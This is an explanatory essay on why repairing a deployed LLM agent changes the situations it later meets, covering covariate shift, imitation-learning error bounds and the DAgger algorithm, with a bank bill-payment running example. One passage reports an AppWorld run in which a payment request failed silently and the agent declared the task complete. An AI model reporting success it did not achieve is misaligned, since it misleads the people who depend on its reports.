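# How Fixing a Deployed Agent Changes the Situations It Will Face Next

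## Why does a fix to an agent change what the agent sees next?

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out a task in many steps. At each step, the model reads a record of what has happened so far and picks an action, such as a database query, a payment or a message to a customer. Ordinary code executes the action and adds the result to the record for the next step. Companies use these agents for customer service, programming and research, and keep repairing them after release, usually because somebody noticed a particular failure. A repair changes some of the agent's actions, which partly determine what happens next. The repaired agent can therefore meet situations that the old one never met, and tests that developers gathered from the old one may not cover them.

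For example, a bank might use an agent to handle bill payments. A customer asks it to pay a credit card bill. In the first five steps, the agent greets the customer, checks their identity, opens their record, reads the bill and lists their accounts. At step 6, it has to choose which account to pay from, and it picks the first one listed. For some customers with several accounts, that is a savings account that can't be used to pay bills, so the bank's system returns an error and the agent apologizes and aborts. The engineers find the mistake in the logs and correct it. When they rerun step 6 on the recorded cases, the agent picks the right account every time.

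The agent then continues to step 7, a balance check, and somewhere between there and step 20 it has to make a payment with real money. The old bug was a nuisance, but it had always stopped the agent before that payment when a customer had several accounts. The agent may handle the payment well, since it has made plenty for people with a single account. But customers with several accounts are also more likely to hold a joint one, and the bank's rules may require the other holder's approval before money leaves it. The agent has never had to deal with that requirement.

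*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps, in which the agent had to file a payment request. The agent left out a required email address, so the request failed, but the code around the model hid the error and reported success. At step 6, the agent declared the task complete. The paper's repair lets the agent finish only when there is evidence that the payment request exists. After that repair, the same run cannot end at step 6 in the same way. The agent has to read an error message and respond to it, which the earlier version never had to do.

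### The contrast with a classifier

A spam filter is a useful comparison, because the bank engineers' habit of retrying recorded cases works well there. The filter reads an email and outputs a label. If it gets one email wrong, the next email is the one that would have arrived anyway. Engineers who correct the filter can rerun it on the emails they already have, and the score is a fair estimate of how it will do tomorrow. (Spammers do adapt to filters, but that takes a while, and it happens outside the filter's handling of any one email.)

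Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples are i.i.d., meaning that they are independent of one another and all come from the same distribution, whatever the predictor does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) start *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced the training algorithm DAgger, from the observation that sequential tasks violate this assumption because a learner's predictions affect the inputs it receives later. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that low error on held-out examples implies low error in use in ordinary supervised learning, but that this inference is no longer safe once a learner's actions affect its inputs.

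In their field, a policy is the rule, learned or programmed, by which an agent chooses an action in each state, and a state is everything the agent's next action depends on. A run, also called a trajectory or rollout, is one episode from the start of a task to its end. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in a run. The bank's failing runs had a horizon of 6, and the fix raised it to 20.

A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs when that policy is in control. Ross and colleagues define it as the probability of each state at each step, averaged over steps 1 to T, given that the policy made all the earlier choices. Because the distribution depends on the policy, changing the policy generally changes the distribution. When the environment is complicated and its workings are unknown, nobody can calculate the distribution, and the only way to sample it is to run the policy.

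Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. It can have causes unrelated to the model, such as a scratched camera lens, but here the cause is the agent's own behavior. Data is on-policy if it comes from running the agent in question and off-policy if it comes from running any other policy, including an earlier version of the same agent. The bank's archive of logs was on-policy when the engineers read it and became off-policy as soon as they shipped the fix. If the fix doesn't change how the agent behaves with single-account customers, the old logs of those runs still describe the new agent. But the logs of the runs that prompted the fix don't describe the new agent from step 7 on.

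### What the state of an LLM agent includes

A simple robot's state might be its position and speed. An LLM agent's state is much bigger, and the agent wrote a good part of it. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank for testing customer-service agents and defines its state as the bank's database and the full record of the interaction. The agent can't see the database directly, so it has to infer the contents from its tools' output and what the customer tells it. A task requires about 9.5 tool calls on average and as many as 33, so the record gets long.

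That record goes back into the model. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, point out that the input for an agent's next action typically contains all its previous turns, including its tool calls and written-out reasoning. An action at step 6 can therefore affect step 7 in two ways, which Spencer and colleagues distinguish for sequential tasks in general. It may change the environment, as when the bank's system opens the chosen account, and it also becomes part of the next input. If the agent wrongly writes at step 3 that the customer wants to use their savings, nothing in the database changes, but the sentence is still in the model's input at step 15.

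A bug in March 2026 showed how much an agent's earlier words matter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the bug, which affected Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The model's reasoning normally stays in the history, so later turns include the reasons for earlier edits. Engineers meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the code cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

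The model reads only what the surrounding code passes to it, which can be less than the full history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the session, a complete log of events, from the context window, the limited text that the model can process at once. When a long task overflows the window, the code summarizes or trims the older parts, so a fact can be in the log but missing from the model's input. It still seems right to define the state as the whole history plus the condition of the environment, since later code may retrieve any part of that history. But a new rule for summarizing changes the agent's inputs even if nobody changes the model or its instructions.

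### Kinds of fix and how local they are

A fix is any change meant to remove an observed failure. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) divides an agent into its model, its context (prompt and memory), its tools and the architecture that controls the order of steps. Developers make fixes to all four. The number of states in which a fix changes the agent's choice of action is more useful for predicting what the agent will see next than which part was edited. Those states are the fix's changed set, and a local fix is one whose changed set is small.

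Retraining the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is the least local option. The same weights produce every choice the model makes, so retraining could change its behavior in any state. According to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), retraining also requires training infrastructure, risks catastrophic forgetting (a network losing old skills as it learns new ones) and needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks for every update. Most teams leave the weights alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on interviews and a survey of practitioners, reports that 70% of production agents rely on prompting an off-the-shelf model instead.

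Editing the prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads at every step, is much easier, but its effects are hardly more local. The bank could add a line telling the agent to ask which account to use if the customer has several. The line is meant for step 6, but the model reads it at all twenty steps, and only the model's interpretation confines it to accounts. The agent might start asking customers to choose between addresses too. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to reduce chatter in Claude Code by adding an instruction that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt code quality, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Wording can also have subtler side effects. In an Anthropic post about agents that design web pages, an engineer recalls that the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the results toward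 one look.

A stored lesson or skill falls somewhere in the middle. Tablan and colleagues have an agent write a rule after each finished task, in the form WHEN this situation, THEN that action, which later runs can look up. The WHEN part is meant to limit where the rule applies, but that limit depends on how well the search retrieves the rule and how well the model judges whether it applies. Other designs use code to decide when to step in. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) gives each skill one function that decides whether to activate and another that intervenes, and the deciding function is not allowed to call a language model. *Sentry* (2026) monitors an agent's last few steps and adds recovery advice only after it detects a failure. The fix then affects whatever situations the detector flags, including false alarms.

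Changing a tool's code affects every task in which the agent calls that tool. Suppose the bank rewrites the account lookup so that it leaves out accounts that cannot pay bills. The model still picks the first entry, which is now one that can pay bills. But every other task that uses the lookup also gets the shorter list, including a customer's request to close a savings account that the list now omits.

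A guard is code that checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for customer-service agents. It inspects only the calls that change something outside the agent, such as a refund or a cancellation, and ignores lookups. Each of its 28 rules is a short test on recorded facts, for instance that the order a customer wants to return has been delivered. The guard lets a call through, sends it back to the model with the rule it broke, or refuses it. An engineer can read such rules and list in advance the states in which they can act, which nobody can do for a prompt or a set of weights. But the same system also keeps a ledger of facts from earlier lookups and inserts it into the prompt before every call to the model, so the ledger can influence any choice the agent makes.

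Locality describes where a fix alters the agent's choice, not how far the consequences extend. For example, the bank could fix step 6 with a guard that rejects any account unable to pay bills. The guard would act only at that step, but the model would then read the rejection, pick another account and go on through fourteen further steps with a rejection message in its history that no earlier run contained. Rewording the farewell at step 20 would create no new situations in that run, because the run ends there.

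### How the change reaches later inputs

A fix most directly affects the later steps of the same run, because both the environment and the user respond to what the agent does. In the simulated bank of Shi and colleagues, one customer is scripted to mention finding a debit card in a jacket pocket if the agent freezes all three of their cards. An agent that freezes only two never receives this message. Even a fix that doesn't correct an outright mistake can have this kind of effect. Lauffer observes in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that an agent that merely takes a different approach to a problem can end up in a completely different run. An update can also arrive partway through a run, so that the new version has to continue from a history the old version wrote. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based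 Agents*, drawing on Anthropic's experience with a research agent. Developers can observe most of these changes by running the repaired agent live on old tasks.

A fix also changes later runs by changing what earlier runs leave behind. On long projects, one agent writes a file that the next agent reads and builds on. If a fix changes what the first agent writes, the second starts from different work, even though nobody has edited the second agent. Shared memory spreads the effect further. In the system of Tablan and colleagues, a lesson from one session becomes available to every agent connected to the same store, across users and even across models. The bank's database also carries effects from one run to the next, although nobody designed it as a memory. Once the agent makes payments for customers with several accounts, those customers can query, dispute or reverse the payments next month.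 A test that resets everything between tasks will miss these effects, so testers have to run tasks in sequence and keep what each one leaves behind.

Finally, users may bring different tasks. Customers who got an apology from the agent will have phoned the bank instead or given up. When they find that the agent can now pay their bills, some will come back with requests that used to be pointless, such as splitting one bill across two accounts. The bank may also start sending the agent cases that it used to send to staff. This argument rests on how people tend to behave, and the size of the effect surely varies a lot between products. It might be almost absent for an agent that does one narrow job for users who have no alternative. Running the repaired agent on old tasks will not reveal the effect, because those tasks do not include requests that customers had no reason to make before the fix.

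## How do small errors compound when an agent copies an expert?

Researchers who trained robots and game-playing programs met this problem long before LLM agents existed. They could measure it by comparing their agents' performance with an expert's. In imitation learning, an agent (the learner) learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The expert may be a person, a slow but accurate planning program or a larger model. The simplest method, behavior cloning, is ordinary supervised training on the states the expert visited, with the expert's action in each state as the right answer. A company that trains a small language model on the recorded runs of a big one is doing behavior cloning.

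Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much the learner's mistakes can cost. Suppose that every step of a run costs between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the average total cost of a run of T steps under policy π. Write π* for the expert's policy. Let ε be the learner's error rate, meaning how often it picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

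J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The T² is worrying because doubling the length of a task can quadruple the damage from mistakes, where growth in proportion to T would only double it. This can happen with no change in the error rate that the developers measure.

### The first error and everything after it

To see where the square comes from, imagine that the learner and the expert start the same task side by side, with the same luck, so that the same action in the same state has the same result for both. Until they first choose differently, they are in identical states, and those are states the expert visits. The chance that they part ways at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step. After that there is no guarantee about the learner, which may be somewhere the expert never went. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step,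 or T − t + 1 in all. Adding up over the steps gives

extra cost ≤ ε₁T + ε₂(T − 1) + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε.

The last step holds because ε is the average of the T separate error rates, so they sum to Tε.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simpler version in which the learner errs with the same probability ε at every step. The first error then falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), since the learner has to get the previous t − 1 steps right. With a 1% error rate, the learner completes a 50-step run without an error 60.5% of the time (0.99^50). If its first error makes it lose that step and every later one, it loses an average of 27.6 steps in the other 39.5% of runs, or 10.9 steps across all runs. If it instead loses only the step where it errs and then carries on as before, the average loss is 50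 × 0.01 = 0.5 steps. Testing the learner on the expert's states gives a 1% error rate in both cases.

For these numbers T²ε is 25, more than twice 10.9. The difference depends on when the errors happen, and some tasks do reach the bound, so it is tight. An average error rate of 1% over 50 steps is half an error per run. If all the errors happen on step 1, half of all runs go wrong immediately and lose all 50 steps, so the average loss is 25. Ross and colleagues quote an example from the 2010 paper in which the learner's cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. This is the cost of a learner that loses the whole run with probability εT and otherwise matches the expert.

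They also quote a formula that Kääriäinen published in 2006 for predicting a sequence one item at a time. It applies to a string of bits in which an error makes every later bit wrong until a second error happens to flip them back. With T = 50 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 9.4 mistakes per run, almost as many as a learner that never recovers would make.

### What an error costs if the expert takes over

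Many mistakes are easy to correct. To measure this, Ross and colleagues imagine that the learner reaches a state on its own, takes one action, and then hands over to the expert for the rest of the run. They compare the cost with what it would have been if the expert had taken over one action earlier. The recoverability constant, u, is the largest such difference over all actions and all states the learner reaches. When the bank's agent picks a savings account that can't pay bills, a competent clerk who took over would read the error message and pick another account, so the mistake adds a step or two. If the agent pays the wrong company, the clerk may be unable to get the money back before the run ends, and the cost can be as large as the number of steps left.

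With this constant they proved a different bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where ε is now the learner's error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches. The proof uses a chain of mixed policies. For T = 50 there are 51 of them, and number k lets the learner act for the first k steps and the expert for the rest. Number 0 is the expert and number 50 is the learner. Numbers k and k − 1 both have the learner in charge up to step k − 1, so they arrive at step k in the same states, and both have the expert in charge after step k. They can differ only in the action at step k. The gap in cost between them is at most u times the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert there. Adding up the 50 gaps gives u(ε₁ + … + ε₅₀), which is uTε.

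At a 1% error rate over 50 steps, the limit is 0.5 if u is 1, 1.5 if u is 3, and 25 again if u is 50. According to Ross and colleagues, u stays small when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, returning to the kind of state it would have been in without the mistake. If performance is measured only by the number of disagreements with the expert, u is never more than 1.

In this bound, ε is the error rate on the learner's states, and it has to be low, but behavior cloning keeps down the error rate on the expert's states. If an expert driver always stays in the middle of the lane, the demonstrations contain no examples of steering back from the edge. The expert could steer back at once, so u is small. But even though u is small, a cloned driver that drifts to the edge may do the wrong thing there nearly every time. The learner has to be taught what to do in the states it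 reaches itself, which is the purpose of the DAgger algorithm.

### Tasks with no way back

That kind of teaching can't help if mistakes are irreversible. Rajaraman and colleagues studied tasks with a finite number of states, S, and a learner that gets N expert demonstrations. A behavior cloner can copy the expert in any state that a demonstration visited at the same step, so it errs only in the other states. The expert meets those states at most about S/N of the time. Substituting S/N for ε gives an expected loss of order ST²/N.

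They then proved that no method can do better on every task, even if it can act in the environment for N runs and ask the expert what to do in each state. Their proof uses a task with one dead-end state. In every other state, the expert's action leads to a new state drawn at random, while any other action leads to the dead end, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the run. A learner in the dead end also can't find out what the expert would do in other states. It learns the most by following the expert's advice at every step, which gives it N expert runs, the same data the behavior cloner had.

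This fits the uTε bound, because even the expert cannot leave the dead end, so u is close to T. The 2010 tightness example shows that a learner with error rate ε can lose T²ε, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning learns that task perfectly from a single demonstration. Their result is stronger in one respect, because it shows that on some tasks every learner with N runs must lose about that much. A learner that knows exactly how the environment responds to each action can do better, and they give a method for that case whose loss grows with T^1.5 instead of T².

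*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It describes a model that gets every step in a chain of T reasoning steps right except the last, where its mistake leads to a state with no route to the correct answer. With a chain of 50 steps, the model would score 98% on a test that sampled the steps evenly, but it would fail every complete chain.

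### Guarantees that do not depend on the horizon

These results gave behavior cloning a poor reputation among theorists, although people kept using it successfully. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) then proved a guarantee for behavior cloning in which the horizon doesn't appear.

Their version trains with logarithmic loss (log loss), which is also how language models learn from text. For each action in the demonstrations, the learner pays log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to that action. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so minimizing the total over all steps means finding the policy under which the recorded runs, taken whole, are most likely. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, the learner's shortfall in reward is then at most

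8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrated runs, R is the maximum total reward for a run, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ is the chance the guarantee fails. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a δ of 5%, the limit is 1.4% of R, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000.

The guarantee requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy (a condition called realizability), that the total reward R doesn't grow with the length of the run, and that the set of policies doesn't get richer as runs get longer. The last condition usually holds if the learner uses the same parameters at every step. The table shows how the guaranteed limit grows with T for a deterministic expert, following Foster and colleagues.

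| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | No growth | Proportional to T |
| Each step can earn up to 1 | Proportional to T | Proportional to T² |

The bottom right corner is the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, so the two results agree there.

The guarantee is also consistent with the 2010 theorem, because the two hold different things fixed. Let q be the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. Runs without a disagreement lose nothing and the others lose at most R, so the average loss is at most R × q. The value of q is the same on the expert's runs and the learner's own, since the two coincide until the first disagreement. Foster and colleagues regard this symmetry as perhaps the most critical step of their proof, because it removes the mismatch between training and use. If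 each step can add up to 1 to the loss, then R = T, and since q is at most Tε, the average loss is at most T × Tε, which is the 2010 bound.

The 2010 theorem holds the error per step fixed, so q, the chance of at least one error in a run, rises as runs get longer. At 1% per step, q is 39.5% over 50 steps and 99.3% over 500. The 2024 theorem instead holds the number of demonstrated runs fixed, and training on whole runs keeps q down. To keep q at 39.5% over 500 steps, the error per step has to fall to about 0.1%. It can fall that far if one rule covers every step, because a longer run then adds nothing new to learn. Training that only counts wrong actions doesn't achieve this reduction in general, even with only two policies to choose from.

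Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training learners with the same network design as their experts, which made realizability hold. The shortfall didn't grow noticeably with the horizon on a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did on a task of closing brackets in the right order. Longer bracket strings need a more complex policy, so that task broke the condition that what the learner has to learn stays the same as the horizon grows.

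The guarantee is weaker for an expert that acts partly at random, as a language model does when it samples its output, because the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. If every step can earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² even when the parameters are shared.

### When the learner cannot match the expert

A small model may not be able to represent everything a large one does, and a human expert may use information that never reaches the agent. For example, a bank clerk might see on screen that an account is joint, while the agent's lookup tool omits this. Realizability fails in both cases, and theorists then call the set of policies misspecified.

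Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyzed log-loss training in this situation in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compare the learner's distribution over whole runs with the expert's, using a standard measure called squared Hellinger distance. Even if the best available policy is very close to the expert, training can settle on one that is about T times further away, and more data doesn't fix this. The limit on lost reward grows with the square root of T, which is about 7 for 50 steps. When a language model trains token by token, T counts tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), and a single agent run can contain thousands.

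They also proved that every method that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. A method that compares whole runs avoids it but is impractical to compute. For one simple family of models, no efficient method can entirely remove the growth in error, under a standard cryptographic assumption. It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. The proof about all token-by-token methods relies on a mismatch of 2^−T between the expert and the best policy, which is far too small to notice. For plain log loss, though, the growth also appears with larger mismatches. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) raises a more general objection. Human writers surely don't follow a policy that a language model can represent exactly, yet models that learn from their text work well.

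Misspecification also changes the case for interactive learning, in which the learner acts and asks the expert for help. Foster and colleagues proved that when realizability holds, interactive learning can't improve on log-loss behavior cloning in general without further assumptions about the set of policies. But they give a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule and the second follows a simple one. A cloned learner has to master the complicated rule, while an interactive learner can get the first step wrong and learn how to correct it at the second.

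*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive method in which the learner has to represent only how good each action is, rather than the expert's exact choices. In the paper's experiments on standard control tasks, the method did better than both behavior cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

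The expert may also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) offers this as a reason language models often learn better from a teacher's feedback on their own outputs than from the teacher's finished examples, although theory suggests the examples should be enough. When the feedback is noisy, a guarantee that doesn't depend on the horizon needs an extra condition on the noise.

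### Continuous actions

The guarantees so far are based on how often the learner picks exactly the expert's action. That makes sense for words or menu choices, but a steering angle is a real number, which the learner will almost never match exactly. The learner's error rate can therefore be 100% even if every angle is only slightly off.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small deviations can grow exponentially when an agent copies an expert's continuous actions. This can happen even in very stable systems, where the effect of a single nudge quickly dies away. In their example, the agent's error in use over T steps is at least on the order of 1.05^T times its training error, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 for 50 steps and 17,000 for 200.

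The problem arises because the learner doesn't know exactly how the system responds. The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert whose corrections steady that system but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which system the learner is in. Any method that learns only from demonstrations is vulnerable if its policy is smooth and any randomness in the policy is the same in every state. More complex policies can avoid the problem. In the simulations of Simchowitz and colleagues, plain behavior cloning went badly off course, a diffusion policy (one that generates actions the way image generators make pictures) did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Demonstrations that vary enough around the expert's usual path can also prevent the problem. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method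 that learns without interaction can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

### Which assumptions fit a deployed LLM agent

An LLM agent writes tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the exponential result doesn't apply to it directly, although it might apply to a model that steers a robot arm. The LLM agent also uses the same weights at every step, so it satisfies the condition on shared parameters.

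The quadratic bound overstates the danger when all that counts is whether the task succeeds, because total reward then has a fixed limit. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which is about web agents, both cite quadratic growth as a reason to train agents on their own states. With a single pass or fail at the end, R is 1 and the loss is at most q, which is no more than Tε. An agent with a 1% error rate and no ability to recover fails 39.5% of its 50-step tasks. That failure rate is high, but it doesn't grow quadratically with task length. Quadratic growth returns when harm accumulates step by step, for instance if a confused agent keeps sending customers wrong information.

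Realizability is much more doubtful, because teams often train a small model to copy a larger one, and human experts know things that the logs don't contain. The training objective can also differ from the one in the theorem. Foster and colleagues analyze a plain sum over a whole run, while the standard loss in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* is an average over the tokens of each response, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. All of these theorems also assume that the agent will face the same mix of tasks and the same environment as the expert did, but a deployed agent's users and tools keep changing.

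Most production agents run on an off-the-shelf model with a prompt, so they have no expert demonstrations for their task and the 2024 guarantee doesn't cover them. The argument about the first disagreement still applies, because it holds for any two policies, including the same agent before and after a fix. Both versions face the same states until they first choose differently.

Recoverability depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A wrong lookup wastes a step, but nobody can undo a sent email or some payments. Since u is a maximum, one irreversible action the agent can take is enough to make it large, even if every other mistake is trivial. Requiring a person's approval for such actions would probably lower u more than any improvement to the agent's routine choices. The agent's own record also complicates recovery, because an expert who took over could ignore an earlier false statement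 in it, while the agent might keep relying on it.

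## What does DAgger guarantee, and what does it need?

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is a training loop that collects an expert's advice on the states a learner reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues designed it to avoid the quadratic growth in error that behavior cloning risks. A company repairs a deployed agent in a similar way. It runs the agent, works out what the agent should have done, changes it and runs it again. DAgger's guarantee therefore gives some idea of what this cycle can achieve and what it requires.

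### The algorithm

Suppose the bank wants to train a small model to pay bills the way its best clerk does. With DAgger, it would repeat these steps for a number of rounds:

1. Run a batch of tasks. At every step, toss a weighted coin to decide whether the clerk or the model acts. The clerk's share of the steps in round i is β_i.
2. Have the clerk write down the right action for every state in those runs, including the states where the model acted.
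3. Add these labeled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the model on the whole collection.

At the end, the bank tests all the models it has trained and keeps the best.

There is no trained model at the start, so β_1 is usually 1 and the first round is plain behavior cloning. Later rounds differ at step 2. When the model picks a savings account and gets an error, the next state contains an error message that the clerk's own runs would never have produced. The clerk then says which account to try instead, and this advice is added to the training data without changing the current run.

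Mixing the clerk's actions into later rounds is optional. Ross and colleagues suggest it because early models make many mistakes and would fill the data with states that better models never visit. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that mixing also makes the early rounds safer. But the clerk's share has to shrink, because even if the clerk acts on only 10% of steps, the model gets through a 50-step run unaided just 0.5% of the time (0.9^50), and the runs show little about where it would go alone. In the simplest version, the clerk acts only in round 1, and Ross and colleagues found that this often works best.

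Keeping the old data stops the learner from swinging between opposite mistakes. For example, a cloned driver might drift to the left edge of its lane, where the expert always advises steering right. If the driver were retrained on that advice alone, it might steer right everywhere and end up at the other edge. Training it on data from both edges and the original demonstrations forces it to find one rule that suits them all. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, likewise argue that training on earlier policies' data prevents oscillation, because each new policy then has to do well in many states.

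### Learning with no regret

The guarantee comes from online learning, a branch of mathematics about making predictions round by round without assuming anything about where the data come from. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces it with a guessing game. In each round, a player guesses a number between 0 and 1, an opponent reveals the true number, and the player pays the square of the difference. The opponent may choose the number after seeing the guess, so no strategy can promise a low total. But the player can compare the total with the cost of the best single guess, repeated in every round. The difference is the regret:

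regret = Σ(x_i − y_i)² − min over x of Σ(x − y_i)²,

where x_i is the guess in round i and y_i is the true number.

One good strategy, called Follow-the-Leader, is to guess the average of all the numbers so far, which is the fixed guess that would have done best up to that point. Orabona proves that its regret over N rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln N, whatever the opponent does. The bound works out to 0.22 per round after 100 rounds and 0.004 after 10,000. The strategy works because one more number barely changes a long-run average, so the player's guess is close to the one they would have made if they had already seen the new number.

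A strategy is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. A no-regret player doesn't necessarily do well. If the numbers alternate between 0 and 1, the best fixed guess is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 every round, and a no-regret player's average loss can stay near that level forever.

### From low regret to a good policy

In DAgger, each round of training is a round of the game, and the learner's guess is a whole policy. A policy's loss in round i is its error rate on the states visited in that round's runs. Those states depend on the policy the learner just chose. The game allows this because the opponent may respond to the guess. Retraining on the pooled data is Follow-the-Leader, because it picks the policy that would have done best over all rounds so far.

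Write ε_N for the average error of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds, and γ_N for the learner's average regret. If the expert's actions are not mixed in, the states in round i are the ones that policy i reaches by itself. Then

lowest error of any policy in the series on its own states
≤ average error of the policies, each on its own states
≤ ε_N + γ_N.

The first inequality holds because the smallest of N numbers can't be larger than their average, and the second is the definition of regret. So at least one policy in the series has a low error rate on the states it reaches itself, provided that ε_N and γ_N are both small. Putting this error rate into the uTε bound gives the main theorem. After enough rounds, some policy π in the series satisfies

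J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T.

The regret γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N for the loss functions that the proof allows, so "enough rounds" means about uT, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a 50-step task with u = 3, that suggests about 150 rounds, with unlimited runs in each. If each round has only a few runs, the theorem requires about u²T² rounds, or 22,500 in this example, although Ross and colleagues think a finer analysis might reduce the growth in T to nearly linear. Mixing in the expert adds more rounds, because the proof gives no useful bound for a round until the expert's share has fallen to 1/T. With 50-step runs, that takes 6 rounds if the share halves each time and 38 if it falls by a tenth each time.

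With enough rounds, the quality of the resulting policy depends on ε_N. Developers can estimate ε_N because it is roughly the training error left after fitting one policy to the pooled data. It may be high even if training went perfectly, because that one policy has to fit every state in the data, including states that only the worst early policies reached.

### What the theorem does not promise

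The theorem guarantees that some policy in the series is good, but it may not be the latest. The proof doesn't show that each round improves on the last, so policy 14 might be good and policy 20 worse. The algorithm therefore ends by testing all the policies. Each one has to be tested in new live runs, because a score on the pooled data would again measure a policy on states that other policies reached. According to Ross and Bagnell, the last policy is also good if the states that successive policies visit stabilize, but that doesn't always happen.

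The guarantee means little when ε_N is high. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) argues that low regret ensures a good policy only if the learner can match the expert almost perfectly throughout the state space. In practice, ε_N is often very large, according to *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (2019). Both papers instead use dynamic regret, which takes the states each policy visits and compares that policy with the best available one on those states. But a policy that reaches bad states can still score well on this measure if no available policy would do much better there.

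*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a racing car at a fork between a paved road and a muddy one. An early policy takes the muddy road, and the expert marks that choice as wrong. If the policy then drives sensibly through the mud, it agrees with the expert at nearly every other step, so its error rate is low even though it loses the race.

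They also prove that DAgger can get stuck permanently. In their example, a robot goes down a tree in three steps, and the only policies available are "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left three times, but in a quarter of runs the robot slips to the right-hand side on the first step, and the expert then goes right twice. "Always left" disagrees with the expert on half a step per run on average and "always right" on one step, so "always left" is better, and behavior cloning finds it given enough demonstrations. But if DAgger starts from a single demonstration that contains the slip, most of its labels are "right", so the learner goes right. Every later run stays on the right-hand side and collects the labels left, right, right, so "right" remains in the majority however many rounds follow. The chance of this bad start is 1 in 4 with one demonstration and 1 in 256 with four.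 The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because ε_N is about a third here.

The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl, so that the best policy moves only slightly when new data arrive. The squared difference in the guessing game is strongly convex. A count of wrong actions isn't, so a few new examples can change which policy is best. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) shows that if no available policy matches the expert, no method that picks one of the available policies each round can guarantee that average regret under that count goes to zero. Letting the learner choose at random among several policies at each step restores the guarantee. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity condition either, so the theorem gives a reason to expect DAgger to work with them but doesn't prove that it will.

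### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so the kart can fall off. A human expert supplied the steering. The learner was a linear rule that turned the colors of a 25-by-19-pixel image into a joystick position five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. Behavior cloning got no better with more laps, because the expert's laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. SMILe, an earlier method that ends with a random mixture of policies, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

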